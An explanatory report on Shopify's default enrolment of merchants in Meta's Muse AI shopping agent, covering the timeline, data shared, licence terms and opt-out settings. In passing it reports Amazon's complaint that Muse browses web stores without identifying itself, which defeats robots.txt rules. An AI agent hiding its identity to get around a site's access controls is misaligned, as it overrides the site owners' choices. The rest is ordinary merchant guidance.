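# Shopify's default enrolment of merchants in Meta's Muse shopping channel

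## What happened when Meta joined Shopify's AI shopping channels

Shopify is a Canadian company whose software runs online stores. The businesses that use it, which Shopify calls merchants, range from one-person workshops to brands such as Gymshark, and there are millions of them, according to Shopify's *The agentic commerce platform* (2026). A merchant lists products, sets prices and handles orders in a private control panel called the admin. Shoppers see only the merchant's own website and buy from the merchant, not from Shopify.

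On 8 September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse, a personal AI agent that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks, including shopping. The same day, Shopify added Meta to the AI services through which its merchants can sell, and eligible stores began sharing their product data with Meta by default. Merchants who didn't want to take part had to change a setting.

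Two parts of Shopify's system made this possible. The first, Agentic Storefronts, lets merchants sell through AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and now Muse, and merchants manage it from the admin. Each assistant or company on the list is an AI channel. The second, Shopify Catalog, is a structured collection of product data from eligible stores that the channels can search. Shopify says that the Catalog holds billions of products and that language models categorise and standardise the entries, which is important because merchants describe their goods in many different ways. When Shopify (2025) introduced Agentic Storefronts, it explained that the Catalog infers a product's category, extracts its attributes, gathers its variants and groups identical items from different stores.

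People talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own web browser. It can fill out forms, send email and book travel, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before it spends money. At launch Meta offered it only in the United States. Most people can use it free, though TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

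### From a request to an order

If a shopper asks Muse for waterproof walking boots in a women's size 8 for under $150, Muse can look for them in two ways. It can browse the web as a person would, or it can query Shopify Catalog. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports the findings of Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the Muse app's code within hours of the launch. He thought browsing was slow and fragile but workable on almost any site, and he called the Catalog queries exact.

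On the second route, her message becomes a search with a product type, a size and a price ceiling. The search returns structured records. According to *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* (Purva, 2026), such records contain titles, descriptions, options, images, prices and availability. Muse can get them without opening any merchant's website.

Meta's software then chooses which boots to show and how to describe them. Shopify only supplies the data, and explains in its help pages that each channel controls the final ranking, the wording and the shopping experience. A shopper may read just one sentence from Muse about a boot, even if the merchant wrote a 300-word description.

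Say she picks a pair from a small shop. If the shop offers direct checkout, she can pay inside Muse without visiting its website. Otherwise Muse sends her to the site to complete the purchase, which makes it a referral order. Kaziukėnas found three automated ways to pay in the code: Muse can type card details into the store's own form, go through a Shopify connection, or use Link, Stripe's payment wallet. Each one pauses for the shopper to choose Allow or Deny, and she can deny all three and go to the shop's site herself.

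Whether the shopper pays through direct checkout or follows the referral, the order appears in the shop's admin and counts towards Meta's sales in Shopify's reports. The shop packs and ships the boots and handles any return.

### The launch of 8 September 2026

Meta's announcement focused on the agent and hardly mentioned merchants. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) places the launch on a Tuesday, consistent with the date of 8 September. It describes Muse as long in development and built on models from the group under Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Meta said that Muse would ask before buying and could pay through Link with a one-time card number, and that Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, was "coming soon". It did not mention Shopify Catalog or disclose that Muse could already search the products of Shopify stores.

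Shopify announced this in its changelog, the running list of changes to its software, under the title "Meta is now an AI channel in your admin". In the summary, Shopify told merchants that Meta now appeared beside their other AI channels in Agentic Storefronts, and added: "Your products are shared with Meta by default through Shopify Catalog." The sentence is in the present tense because the sharing had already begun by the time merchants read it.

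Shopify also published a launch post for a wider audience. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* summarises the post as saying that Muse searches the Catalog for relevant products and supports purchases in the app with Shop Pay. Meta described that payment option as still to come.

Shopify made its announcement on 8 September 2026, according to its changelog. The changelog entries are dated without years, but one from later that month announces a tax change "starting October 23, 2026". Purva's article of 9 September also dates the update to the day before. *Shopify mete tu catálogo en Muse de Meta sin pedir permiso* (2026), a Spanish commentary from TIC's en la Web, instead puts Shopify's announcement on 10 September, two days after Meta's. The commentary was published on 10 September, and its author may have taken the day of writing for the day of the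 news.

The two-day difference matters because an announcement on the 10th might have given merchants a short period when Muse existed but did not yet include their products. In fact, they had no such period. TIC's en la Web was right on the substance, highlighting the words "by default" and noting that merchants could manage both Catalog access and direct checkout from the admin.

It is unclear how much warning merchants got. Shopify's changelog has no earlier entry about a Meta channel, and neither Purva nor the Spanish commentary mentions advance notice, though Shopify may have given some. People who followed the trade press could have expected Meta to join. The Paypers' *Shopify launches agentic storefronts across major AI platforms*, an account of the ChatGPT rollout earlier in the year, noted that Shopify expected its Universal Commerce Protocol to power checkout in some Meta products.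 Shopify developed the protocol with Google as an open standard that lets AI agents deal with any store in the same way. Meta joined the council that steers it on 24 April, according to PPC Land, but small merchants do not usually follow the membership of technical councils.

Amazon, by contrast, had blocked Muse from its retail website, Albu (2026) reported on 22 September in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*. But Amazon was deciding largely about its own site, while Shopify was deciding for a great many separate businesses.

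### The steps that came before

Shopify could announce the Meta channel in two sentences because it had spent the previous nine months putting everything else in place.

Shopify introduced Agentic Storefronts on 10 December 2025, naming ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot as places where merchants could sell. The announcement is ambiguous about whether merchants had to opt in. Shopify promised "one quick setup" in the admin, after which the Catalog would carry a store's products to AI chats everywhere, with a switch for each platform, which suggests that the merchant acts first. But in the same text Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, said, "We're making every Shopify store agent-ready by default."

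On 11 January 2026, Shopify announced the protocol with Google and new channels in Google's AI Mode and the Gemini app. On Monday 12 January, it notified merchants that their products would go on sale inside AI channels. Steiner (2026) reported the notice the next day in *Sellers Look to Opt Out of Agentic Checkout* and gave the starting date as 26 January. She asked Shopify why the arrangement was opt-out instead of opt-in. A spokesperson replied that merchants were "automatically enabled to sell in AI chats following an opt-out period" and could switch channels on and off in the admin, but did not give a reason. Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, made similar announcements about its sellers' listings in the same weeks.

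The accounts also differ on timing. Manic's *Your Website Just Became Optional?* describes the stores as already connected when the notice went out. Steiner's account is better supported, since she had the starting date from the notice and a statement from Shopify, and an opt-out period makes little sense if selling has already begun. Merchants therefore had two weeks to opt out before sales started.

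ChatGPT came next. On Wednesday 11 March, Shopify emailed merchants that the ChatGPT channel would arrive later that month and "will launch by default for your store". Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) quotes the email, which Shopify confirmed. The email also described buyers completing purchases inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI was then retreating from Instant Checkout, its system for paying within the chat. Shopify clarified to Modern Retail that buyers would typically finish on the merchant's own storefront, in a browser window inside the ChatGPT app or in a separate tab.

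Shopify activated the feature on 24 March for all eligible merchants, with no opt-in and no app to install, according to eCommerce Fastlane's *Shopify Agentic Storefronts*. The exact date comes from the trade press, because Shopify's changelog has no entry for it. However, it fits the email's "later in March", and Shopifreaks' *Shopify stores are now shoppable inside ChatGPT (again, LOL)* (2026) treated the integration as live on 30 March.

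On 11 May Shopify moved Agentic Storefronts to its own page in the admin. Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026) describes products as "automatically accessible" to channels such as ChatGPT and Copilot. It says merchants can now use the page to follow their performance across channels, see which searches their products rank for, and get suggestions for improving their product data. The legal terms may also have changed that month. Shugert's *Shopify Agentic Storefronts May 2026* (2026), an agency blog post, mentions a notice from Shopify that new terms from 25 May would let AI channels use Catalog data in more ways.

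By September, Shopify could add a channel as one more line in a list, with no new feature, page or request, and the default option "Allow Shopify to manage for me" covered it. The known warning fell from 14 days in January and 13 in March to none in September. In Shopify's defence, merchants had already heard about the arrangement twice, and only the assistant's name was new. But a merchant may be happy to appear in ChatGPT and still have reasons to keep a catalogue away from Meta, and neither the January notice, as Steiner reported it, nor the March email gave that merchant any cause to think about Meta.

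### The report of 2 October

The story reached the wider search-marketing industry on 2 October 2026, when the trade news site Search Engine Journal published *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* by Slobodan Manic, host of the No Hacks podcast. The article's summary line gives the central fact: "One default setting shared eligible Shopify stores' products with Meta on launch day" (Manic, 2026).

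Manic's account agrees with Shopify's changelog on the date and the default, but Manic limited the claim to eligible stores. Shopify wrote "your products" in the changelog summary without that limit, so a merchant cannot tell from the summary alone whether a particular store was included.

The headline is broader than the summary because it covers every new channel, of which Meta's is only the latest. A September report by TIC's en la Web supports the broader claim. Citing Shopify's own blog, it said the Catalog goes automatically to current and future channels if the merchant allows it. A store that keeps the default will therefore be added automatically to the next assistant that signs up with Shopify, as it was to Muse.

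## How to tell whether a store is enrolled and what Meta receives

The small shop that sells walking boots did not have to apply to Meta, install an app or answer an email for Muse to find its products on 8 September. The boots reached Meta in five steps:

1. The store and its products met Shopify's requirements for Shopify Catalog.
2. Shopify put the products in the Catalog automatically.
3. The managed setting, "Allow Shopify to manage for me", was on. It is on unless someone turns it off.
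4. Shopify added Meta to the AI channels available to the store.
5. Because the managed setting was on, Meta got Catalog access, which is permission to read the store's products through the Catalog.

A merchant can turn off the managed setting or withdraw Meta's access, but cannot opt out of the Catalog itself, which Shopify also uses for storefront search and its shopping app, Shop. A product can therefore be in the Catalog while Meta has no access to it.

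### Which stores and products qualify

Muse may be able to find a product that it cannot sell through direct checkout, because direct checkout has more requirements for both the store and the product.

| | For Muse to find a product | For direct checkout in Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Meets the Catalog's requirements | Also not a subscription, a bundle, a customisable product or a product sold only to businesses |
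| Store policies | Terms of service, privacy policy, and return and refund policy complete and visible | The same |
| Guest checkout | Shoppers can buy without an account | The same |
| Country | Accounts differ (see below) | The store sells to the United States and the customer is there |

The conditions on policies and guest checkout come from Klaviyo, a marketing software company, and Noriega (2026), whose post for the Shugert agency, *Shopify's New Rules for AI Shoppers (May 2026)*, covers the May terms. Klaviyo says stores must meet them to use any agentic storefront, while Noriega says they are required for "full functionality", so a store that lacks one may still be visible in some channels. The direct-checkout column also includes what Purva took from Shopify's documentation for Meta.

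Noriega also wrote that, as of March, the store itself had to be in the United States. Klaviyo has no such condition, and Purva mentions only selling to the United States. Purva's account is newer and specific to Meta, so a Canadian shop that ships to the United States has reason to assume it can qualify.

A store can meet every published condition and still be left out, because Shopify's terms let it decide eligibility at its sole discretion and each channel can add its own requirements. Noriega reported that merchants whose stores did not yet qualify could set their preferences in advance, and that the new terms would apply once the stores qualified. If the managed setting is on, a merchant who publishes a missing refund policy could therefore enrol the store in several AI channels without meaning to.

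### What the managed setting switches on

According to Bily's *Shopify AI channels*, a guide from August 2026, the managed setting combines three decisions:

- **Available channels.** Every AI channel that Shopify currently offers the store is active.
- **Direct checkout.** It is on wherever the channel supports it.
- **Future channels.** Shopify enrols the store in new channels as it adds them.

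A merchant can look up the available channels and decide whether she likes them. Future channels are harder to judge because she agrees to share her products with companies that Shopify has not yet named. Stores that kept the default in spring agreed to share their products with Meta before Shopify had named it.

Shopify presents default enrolment as a convenience. It argues that an AI service without structured data has to scrape websites, which often gives shoppers old prices and wrong stock levels. A merchant could send each service its own product feed, but would then have to learn each one's categories and repeat the work at every launch. That is a good argument for a shared catalogue, but it doesn't explain why a new company should get access before the merchant has heard of it. Shopify could keep the same catalogue and ask merchants first.

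The three decisions are separable. A merchant who turns the managed setting off can choose channels, checkout and future enrolment herself.

### A fault in automatic enrolment

In spring 2026, the managed setting stopped some merchants from saving products in their stores. Developers described the problem in a Shopify developer forum thread titled *productUpdate fails for bundle products when store has agentic storefronts enabled*. The channel involved was Microsoft Copilot; Meta had not yet joined.

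The developer who opened the thread maintains an app for bundles, which are several products sold together as one. The app creates a product for each bundle, publishes it only to the merchant's online store, and updates it with a Shopify command called productUpdate. In stores with the managed setting on, the command began to fail with the message "Channel Microsoft Copilot does not support bundle products". Merchants also got errors when they tried to save the bundle by hand in the admin.

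The app had never sent a request to publish anything to Copilot, and its command contained no instruction about channels. The developer inferred that Shopify was checking the product against every channel it managed for the store, and rejecting the whole update if any of them could not accept a bundle. The developer thought Shopify should have skipped Copilot instead.

A Shopify employee, posting as Alan_G, agreed that a normal save should not fail for this reason and called it a possible issue on Shopify's side. The workaround was to turn off direct checkout for Copilot, which affected all of a store's products. Shopify then released a fix, but another developer still got the error and supplied the identifier of a failed request, which ends in a timestamp for 28 May 2026. The employee found that this request had failed through a different path. The errors continued daily for a while. The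 same developer later reported about ten days without one, but could not tell whether Shopify had fixed the fault or his clients had just stopped running into it.

Nobody in the thread reported lost sales, and the fault seems to have ended. But Meta's direct checkout does not support bundles either, so a merchant who suddenly cannot save a bundle can check whether the error message includes a channel's name before assuming the bundle app is at fault.

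### Where to read the current state

To check, the merchant opens Sales channels and then Agentic in the admin. Older guides, including Noriega's, list the feature under Settings because Shopify gave it its own page only on 11 May. If the Agentic page does not appear, the store may be ineligible, or the person looking may have a staff account without the right permission. Bily tells merchants to check these two things first.

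On the page, the merchant should check:

- whether "Allow Shopify to manage for me" is on;
- whether Meta is in the list of channels;
- whether Meta has Catalog access;
- whether direct checkout is on for Meta;
- whether new channels join automatically.

If the managed setting is on and Meta is in the list, the store is enrolled. If the setting is off, enrolment depends on Meta's Catalog access. Bily distinguishes between the store-wide state of Catalog access and its state for each channel, so both are worth checking. Bily also advises writing everything down before changing anything, which is sensible because the feature can change without the merchant touching it.

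The same page has a search preview where a merchant can type a query and see how her products appear in Catalog search. If the boots come up, they are in the Catalog. The preview doesn't show whether Meta has access to them or what Muse would do with them.

A merchant on Shopify's community forum understood that her store was in Agentic Storefronts automatically, and asked how to confirm this and see her products as a customer would. Someone at an app company directed her to the Agentic section for the settings and suggested trying questions in ChatGPT and similar services. For Muse, the settings page is better evidence than a test question. Muse can browse the open web, so it may find a shop's boots on the shop's own site without using the Catalog. If the boots do not appear, Meta may still have the record but have ranked other boots higher.

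### What Meta receives

The Catalog record for the boots includes their name, 300-word description, photographs, price, sizes and colours, and whether a size 8 is in stock. Shopify introduces its list of these fields with "such as", which suggests that the list covers the main contents but is not complete.

Shopify adds to what the merchant wrote in a Catalog record, so some of the record may be new to her. Noriega reports that Shopify draws on patterns in billions of transactions. In his example, a merchant files a candle under home decor, and Shopify might identify it as a popular Mother's Day gift based on purchases across the platform. An assistant looking for gifts would then be more likely to find it.

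Merchants can control some of the record on Shopify's Channel mapping page. They can choose which field the Catalog reads for the description, which list price AI agents get, and how the Catalog groups a product's variants. For example, a shop that keeps its full description in a custom field can have the Catalog read that field.

Meta controls the ranking, wording and display, so it can compare the boots with a competitor's pair. Shopify does not promise that an eligible product will appear in any particular answer, or that every connected channel will display it.

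### Customer data before an order

Shopify's description of the Catalog lists product fields but no customer names, addresses or order histories, so enrolment alone doesn't give Meta a shop's customer list.

Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (2026) allow Shopify to give a channel a customer's personal information so that the channel can "initiate, process, or complete" a transaction. Shopify may also share it for order updates, fraud prevention and legal compliance. Because the terms cover initiating a transaction, some data could pass before the order is final, for example when a shopper begins direct checkout and then abandons it. The terms also allow sharing for any use that the merchant has authorised elsewhere, including in the channel's own terms.

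Meta also receives whatever shoppers tell Muse, such as their shoe size or budget. It collects this from them directly, under its own privacy policy, and the shop's settings don't affect it.

The first data shared may be the merchant's own. To enable a store's participation, Shopify may share the name and business contact details on the merchant's account with the channel, for servicing transactions, legal compliance or other uses that the channel's terms authorise. This hardly matters for a company with an office, but a merchant who works from home may have given a home address.

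### Catalog or the Facebook and Instagram channel

Bily's August guide and the accounts of the September launch disagree about where Meta gets its product data. Most AI channels use Shopify Catalog, but according to Bily, Shopify made an exception for Meta and for two Google services, Gemini and AI Mode. Each of these had an older sales channel on Shopify, which Bily described as an "alternative" source of product data. For Meta, that would be the older Facebook and Instagram channel, which sends products to Meta for shops and ads. The September accounts, including Shopify's own changelog, RetailBoss and Purva, give Shopify Catalog as the source.

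For Muse, the September accounts are right. They come from Shopify and are about Muse itself, which did not exist when Bily wrote. Kaziukėnas also found the Catalog queries in the Muse app's code, which is evidence that does not depend on Shopify's word.

Bily was probably describing a different Meta product. In June, Shopify's *Your products optimized for AI* mentioned shopping in "soon Meta ads" but not a personal agent. Purva notes that even after the September update, shoppable ads require the older Facebook and Instagram channel, with product syncing on. If the August documentation was about ads, both accounts were correct when written.

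It is unclear from Bily's word "alternative" whether Meta also uses the older feed for Muse. Either way, a shop with both connections sends its products to Meta by two routes with separate settings, so a merchant who wants to know everything Meta receives has to check both. A merchant who has never installed the Facebook and Instagram channel can still be sharing products through the Catalog.

### The terms behind the sharing

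Shopify's supplemental terms, last updated on 6 October 2026, bind a store for as long as any AI channel is on. When Shopify adds a channel, that channel's terms become part of the agreement for every store where it is enabled, and merchants accept them by continuing to participate. Meta's terms are an addendum to the Meta Seller Agreement. Shopify is not a party to it and disclaims responsibility for Meta's services. So a merchant who left the managed setting unchanged in September accepted seller terms with Meta as well as gaining a new sales channel.

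Earlier versions of the terms suggest when Shopify was preparing for the Meta channel. The 25 May version listed channel terms from Google and Microsoft only. By 7 July, two months before Muse launched, Shopify had added the Meta addendum. The addendum and the June mention of Meta ads both came before the changelog entry of 8 September, but they gave merchants little warning. Neither document named Muse or gave a date, and few merchants reread supplemental terms to check for additions.

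The main permission is a licence to the merchant's "Materials". In Shopify's *Terms of Service* (2026), these include trademarks, photos, videos, written content, code, product reviews and other business data, as well as product descriptions and prices. Shopify may copy, store, display, analyse and index them and create derivative works. It may also pass these rights to the companies that run AI channels, for use "in connection with their platforms, systems, and services". The licence therefore covers much more than the list of Catalog fields. A merchant could not easily object under the licence if Shopify sent Meta the shop's videos or code, though the licence is not evidence that Shopify does so.

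Shopify introduced the present wording in May. Noriega reported that Shopify told millions of merchants that, from 25 May, it would use data more widely to improve discovery, rankings and recommendations. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that Shopify had also added a clause to its main terms on 11 May that subjects anyone who uses Agentic Storefronts to the supplemental terms.

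Noriega does not compare the old licence with the new one, so any estimate of how much the licence widened depends on Shopify's description. Shopify said the purpose was better search and recommendations, but the new licence requires only that a partner's use be connected with its platforms, systems and services, which for a company like Meta covers a great deal.

### Whether Meta may train AI models on the data

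The supplemental terms neither expressly allow nor forbid training, and Shopify does not mention machine learning in the licence. Artists who sell through Shopify have reason to care about this omission, as Alternate Histories' complaint in *E-Commerce Sites Are Giving AI Access To Your Work* shows.

The licence arguably permits model training, because training involves copying, storing and analysing data, and the licence covers all three. Noriega understood the May change as letting partners use product data to improve their own discovery and ranking engines. Such engines often use machine learning, so improving them could involve training a ranking model, though not necessarily the language model that writes Muse's answers.

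The case against rests on a different contract, Shopify's API License and Terms of Use (Shopify, 2026). (An API is the interface through which outside software exchanges data with Shopify.) The version that took effect on 27 February forbids developers to use merchant data to train or improve AI systems, including large language models. The ban covers product information and even anonymous and aggregate data. Developers are exempt only if they have Shopify's prior written consent or, for a particular merchant's data, that merchant's consent. Shopify's *FAQ about updates to our Partner Program Agreement and API License* presents the restriction as protection for merchants and customers, within an update meant to support agentic commerce.

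If Meta reads the Catalog under those API terms, they forbid it to train on the data without consent. But Shopify can give that consent without asking the merchant, which weakens the protection considerably. The API terms are also probably not Meta's whole agreement with Shopify, because they forbid developers to build a product index, whereas the supplemental terms let Shopify give its channel partners the right to index merchants' products. A partner of Meta's size very likely has a separate contract, and that contract, or the addendum to the Meta Seller Agreement, could either allow or prohibit training.

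OpenAI's terms for merchants who send it product feeds directly are more explicit about using merchants' content to improve its services. They allow OpenAI to use the content for a search index and for "improving the OpenAI Services", which could include training. These terms don't affect what Meta may do with Shopify's data, but they show that a merchant has to read the channel's own terms as well as Shopify's.

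The safest conclusion is that merchants have no clear promise against training. A merchant who cares about this should ask Shopify or Meta in writing, preferably before sharing anything, because the licence outlasts participation. Under the main terms, when a merchant closes a store, Shopify keeps the rights it needs for matters that arose while the agreement was in force. Under the supplemental terms, the licence to Materials and any rights Shopify has passed on to partners continue even after every agreement between the merchant and Shopify has ended.

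## Opting out: what each setting stops and what it leaves on

Under Shopify's supplemental terms, merchants are responsible for disabling any AI channel they don't want to take part in. The two main decisions about Meta are whether it may read a merchant's products through Shopify Catalog and whether shoppers may pay inside Muse.

### Changing the settings

The controls are on the Agentic page of the admin.

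1. Open Sales channels, then Agentic, and take a screenshot of the current settings.
2. Turn off "Allow Shopify to manage for me". The controls for individual channels then become available.
3. Turn off automatic enrolment in future channels, or leave it on if Shopify may keep adding new ones.
4. For Meta, turn off direct checkout if shoppers should pay only on the store's own website.
5. For Meta, turn off Catalog access if Meta should stop reading the store's products.
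6. Check the other channels, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, because Shopify no longer manages those either.
7. Reload the page, confirm that the changes are still there, and note the date.

Shopify may rename or move these controls. If the admin no longer matches the steps, merchants can check Shopify's help page "Choosing which AI channels can access your data", which covers both Catalog access and direct checkout.

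Step 2 does not remove the store from Meta. Purva and Bily both describe it as the way to reach the individual settings. Neither says that it disconnects a channel, or whether Meta's own controls start on or off once the merchant takes over. A merchant who stops after step 2 should therefore assume that Meta can still read her products and that direct checkout is still on.

Each choice has a different cost:

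| Choice | What it stops | What continues | What the merchant gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the managed setting and nothing else | Shopify making these decisions for the store | Probably everything in Meta, until she changes Meta's own settings | The convenience of leaving the channels to Shopify |
| Turn off future enrolment | New AI channels joining without her decision | Every channel that is already on, including Meta | An early start in new channels |
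| Turn off direct checkout for Meta | Payment inside Muse through direct checkout | Muse can find the products and send shoppers to her website | Sales to shoppers who won't go to another site |
| Turn off Catalog access for Meta | Meta reading her products through the Catalog, after up to seven days | Other AI channels, Shop, storefront search, the Facebook and Instagram channel, public web pages | Probably most of her visibility in Muse |
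| Turn off product syncing in the Facebook and Instagram channel | The older product feed to Meta | Meta's access through the Catalog | Shoppable ads, and shops on Meta that rely on the feed |
| Mark a product as unlisted | The product appearing in the Catalog, other sales channels, search engines and the store's own search | Sales through a direct link | Nearly every way for customers to find the product |

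According to Bily's account of Shopify's documentation, Shopify can take up to seven days to stop sharing a merchant's products after she turns off Catalog access. Because the sharing with Meta began at once, a merchant who read the changelog on 8 September and turned off access within the hour might still have shared products with Meta until the 15th. To keep a new product from Meta, a shop would need to turn off access at least a week before adding it to the store.

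A merchant can turn the settings back on later. Shopify's terms allow it to charge a fee on sales through some AI channels and to waive the fee for a trial period, but a merchant who leaves a channel after the trial has ended doesn't get another trial if she returns. This doesn't affect sales through Meta for now, since Purva reports that Shopify charges no extra selling fee there.

### Why older advice disagrees

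Merchants who search for help will find people saying they can't opt out, which seems to have been true in March. On 25 March, the owner of Alternate Histories found a ChatGPT icon among the shop's sales channels but no button to uninstall it. After contacting Shopify support, the owner concluded that the only option was to leave Shopify. That week, Sellsletter (2026) quoted another seller who saw ChatGPT enabled "with no way to turn it off".

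Monocle, a software company, gave a slightly different account in a guide for merchants. It said that turning off Agentic Storefronts removed only in-chat checkout, and that AI services could still find a merchant's products through the Catalog.

Shopify's current help page contradicts this. It says merchants can stop individual AI channels from reading their products through the Catalog, and Bily and Purva describe the same control. Shopify probably added it between late March and August. It may have done so on 11 May, when Agentic Storefronts got its own page, though Shopify's changelog entry for that day doesn't mention a new way to opt out. Monocle's guide is still right that AI services can also find products by crawling the web.

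### What merchants cannot refuse

After a merchant withdraws Meta's access, their products stay in the Catalog, which Shopify doesn't let merchants leave. The Shop app and the search box on the merchant's own website still use those product listings.

The rule makes sense for the search box, since a store can't search its own products without an index. It is harder to defend for Shop, where the boots appear alongside other merchants' goods. Bily notes that Shop counts as a separate agentic storefront, owned by Shopify, with its own product and checkout controls. A merchant who objects to Shop as well as Muse has to find and change those controls too.

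AI agents might also find a product through Shop, even if the merchant has turned off every outside channel. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* reported on 18 October that compatible agents can search the Catalog through Shop MCP and prepare purchases for a shopper to approve. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools.) It is unclear whether Muse can use Shop MCP, or whether withdrawing Meta's Catalog access would stop it from doing so.

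### Hiding a single product

Catalog access applies to a whole channel, not to individual products. A merchant who wants to share most of her range with Meta but hold back a few items, such as one artist's prints or a product for wholesale customers, needs another tool.

The closest setting is the Unlisted status, which Shopify added in October 2025. According to Shopify's *New: Unlisted Product Status*, this status hides a product from the store's own search and recommendations, collections, all sales channels, internet searches and the Catalog. Customers can still reach the product through its direct link. Shopify's developer guide, *Unlisted product status*, explains that the product's page also includes an instruction for search engines not to index it.

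Unlisted keeps a product out of the Catalog, but it also hides the product from almost everyone else. If the boot shop unlists a pair to keep it from Muse, customers won't see it on the shop's own boots page or in a Google search. The agency Domaine says in *Shopify unlisted product status* that the product also disappears from Shopify POS, the software that merchants use at a physical till. In the forum thread *Unlisted product status not support by Shop App*, a merchant complained that the Shop app treats unlisted products as drafts, which made the status almost unusable for stores that sell there. Another user replied that the status fills a real gap on the website and has nothing to do with Shop. Unlisted works well for a private sale by link, but not for hiding a product from Meta alone.

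An older tool, a hidden data field named seo.hidden, is less drastic. Unlike Unlisted, it leaves the product in collections and recommendations, according to Domaine, so customers can still come across the boots while browsing the website. Easy Lockdown's *Hide collections/products from sitemaps* says the field takes the product out of the store's sitemap and search, tells search engines not to index the page, and hides the product from Shop, usually after about an hour. That list doesn't mention AI channels, so a merchant can't rely on the field to keep a product from Meta.

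A developer who supports several merchants raised the same problem on Shopify's developer forum, in *Shopify Catalog / Everything In The Shop App Change is really hurting us*. The merchants had products sold only in physical shops, products for wholesale customers, and products that people could view online but not buy. These all needed to be on the website but didn't belong in Shop or ChatGPT. Someone suggested keeping two copies of each product and hiding one, but the developer replied that this didn't cover those cases.

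The developer had also tried relying on the Catalog's eligibility rules, but products without a shipping zone, which should have been ineligible, still appeared in Shop. The developer asked for a simple "exclude from catalog" field, which would solve the problem without hiding anything from human customers. Shopify already has similar fields for search engines.

Some merchants have considered making their products ineligible on purpose. In *AI Opt-Out/Disable Feature Request*, a thread an artist started on Shopify's community forum, one reply mentioned that products with mature content don't qualify for the Catalog. But labelling a product such as walking boots as mature content would be false and might put off the customers the shop wants.

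### Three other routes into the store

Turning off Catalog access closes one route between a store and Meta. An AI agent may still reach the products through the Facebook and Instagram channel, the public website, or new tools Shopify has built into its checkout.

A merchant who installed the Facebook and Instagram channel years ago for ads may have forgotten about it, and changing her Meta settings on the Agentic page may not affect it. She can turn off product syncing in the channel or uninstall it, but either step would end any shoppable ads she runs.

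This older feed might also matter for Muse. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, described an instruction file for Muse that State of Brand had reported, and wrote that shoppers can check out inside the chat only with items in Meta's catalogue. It is unclear whether that catalogue contains products from Shopify Catalog, the older feed or both.

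Blocking access to a shop's public website is harder than turning off Catalog access. Bily warns that after a merchant turns off Catalog access, web crawlers may still copy its product pages for a search engine or an AI service. Rijo reports that Muse checks at most three web stores per request, so Muse's own browser is much less likely than the Catalog to reach a small shop.

Merchants can ask crawlers to stay away in a robots.txt file, as one reply in the artist's thread advised, but compliance is voluntary. The file may do little against Muse in particular, because a rule that names Muse can't work if Muse doesn't identify itself. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that one of Amazon's complaints about Muse was that it doesn't identify itself while browsing.

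Asking visitors to prove they are human might stop it, but could also stop agents that the shop wants to serve. McSaveney cites a TechCrunch report that Walmart's human-verification button was turning agents away, even though Walmart was a Muse partner and wanted the orders. A small shop would have to weigh the same risk and the annoyance to ordinary customers.

### Browser agents at the checkout

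The newest route is WebMCP, a proposed web standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft drafted. Normally, an agent in a browser has to look at a page and guess where to click. With WebMCP, the website gives the agent a list of actions it can use directly, such as searching the products or adding a pair of boots to the cart. Google has been running a trial of it in Chrome since June 2026, and Shopify has written the list of actions for every store on its platform.

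On 28 September, Shopify extended the list to the checkout. McSaveney explains that an agent can now read the checkout, change the delivery address or shipping option, enter a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. Southern (2026) also reported that the shopper must confirm the order, in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*.

Merchants did not have to turn the tools on, and McSaveney found no way to turn them off in Shopify's documentation. Shopify may have an undocumented way to disable them for a store, but ordinary merchants have no setting for this. Shopify's attitude to automated buying has changed a good deal. Digiday once described a default setting on the platform as discouraging unauthorised AI scraping and automated checkout.

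Shopify did put limits on the tools:

- The agent can't change which products are in the order once it reaches the checkout.
- It can't type in a new credit card. It can use a card that the shopper has saved with Shop Pay, or enter a guest's billing address and leave the choice of payment method to the shopper.
- It must show the shopper the current order and total and get permission to place it.
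- It hands security checks from the shopper's bank back to the shopper.

The tools don't appear in checkouts for business customers, in embedded or in-app checkouts, or in Shopify's older three-page checkout unless the shopper uses Shop Pay. They work only in Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome and Edge.

Shopify argues that WebMCP makes agents faster and more reliable. In its own test shops, an agent with WebMCP tools completed all 60 checkouts in about ten seconds each, while an agent that clicked through the pages took nearly three times as long and failed four times. These are Shopify's own figures, but it is plausible that an agent works better from a list of actions than by guessing from a screenshot.

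For a merchant worried about her data, WebMCP matters less than the Catalog. An agent using WebMCP visits one store for one shopper, while Catalog access lets Meta search the whole product range at any time. WebMCP matters more to a merchant who wants people to see her site before they buy. Pop-ups, age checks and suggested extras can stall an agent or have no effect on it, and if a checkout app requires a step, Shopify hands that step back to the shopper. A developer can see which actions a store offers by turning on the WebMCP testing option in Chrome.

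It is unclear whether Muse uses these tools. A week before Shopify released them, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced that Shopify was working with Muse to bring "agentic checkout with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores". The timing suggests a connection, but Muse also has other ways to pay, so Lütke may have meant something else.

### A shop that wants to appear in Muse but sell on its own website

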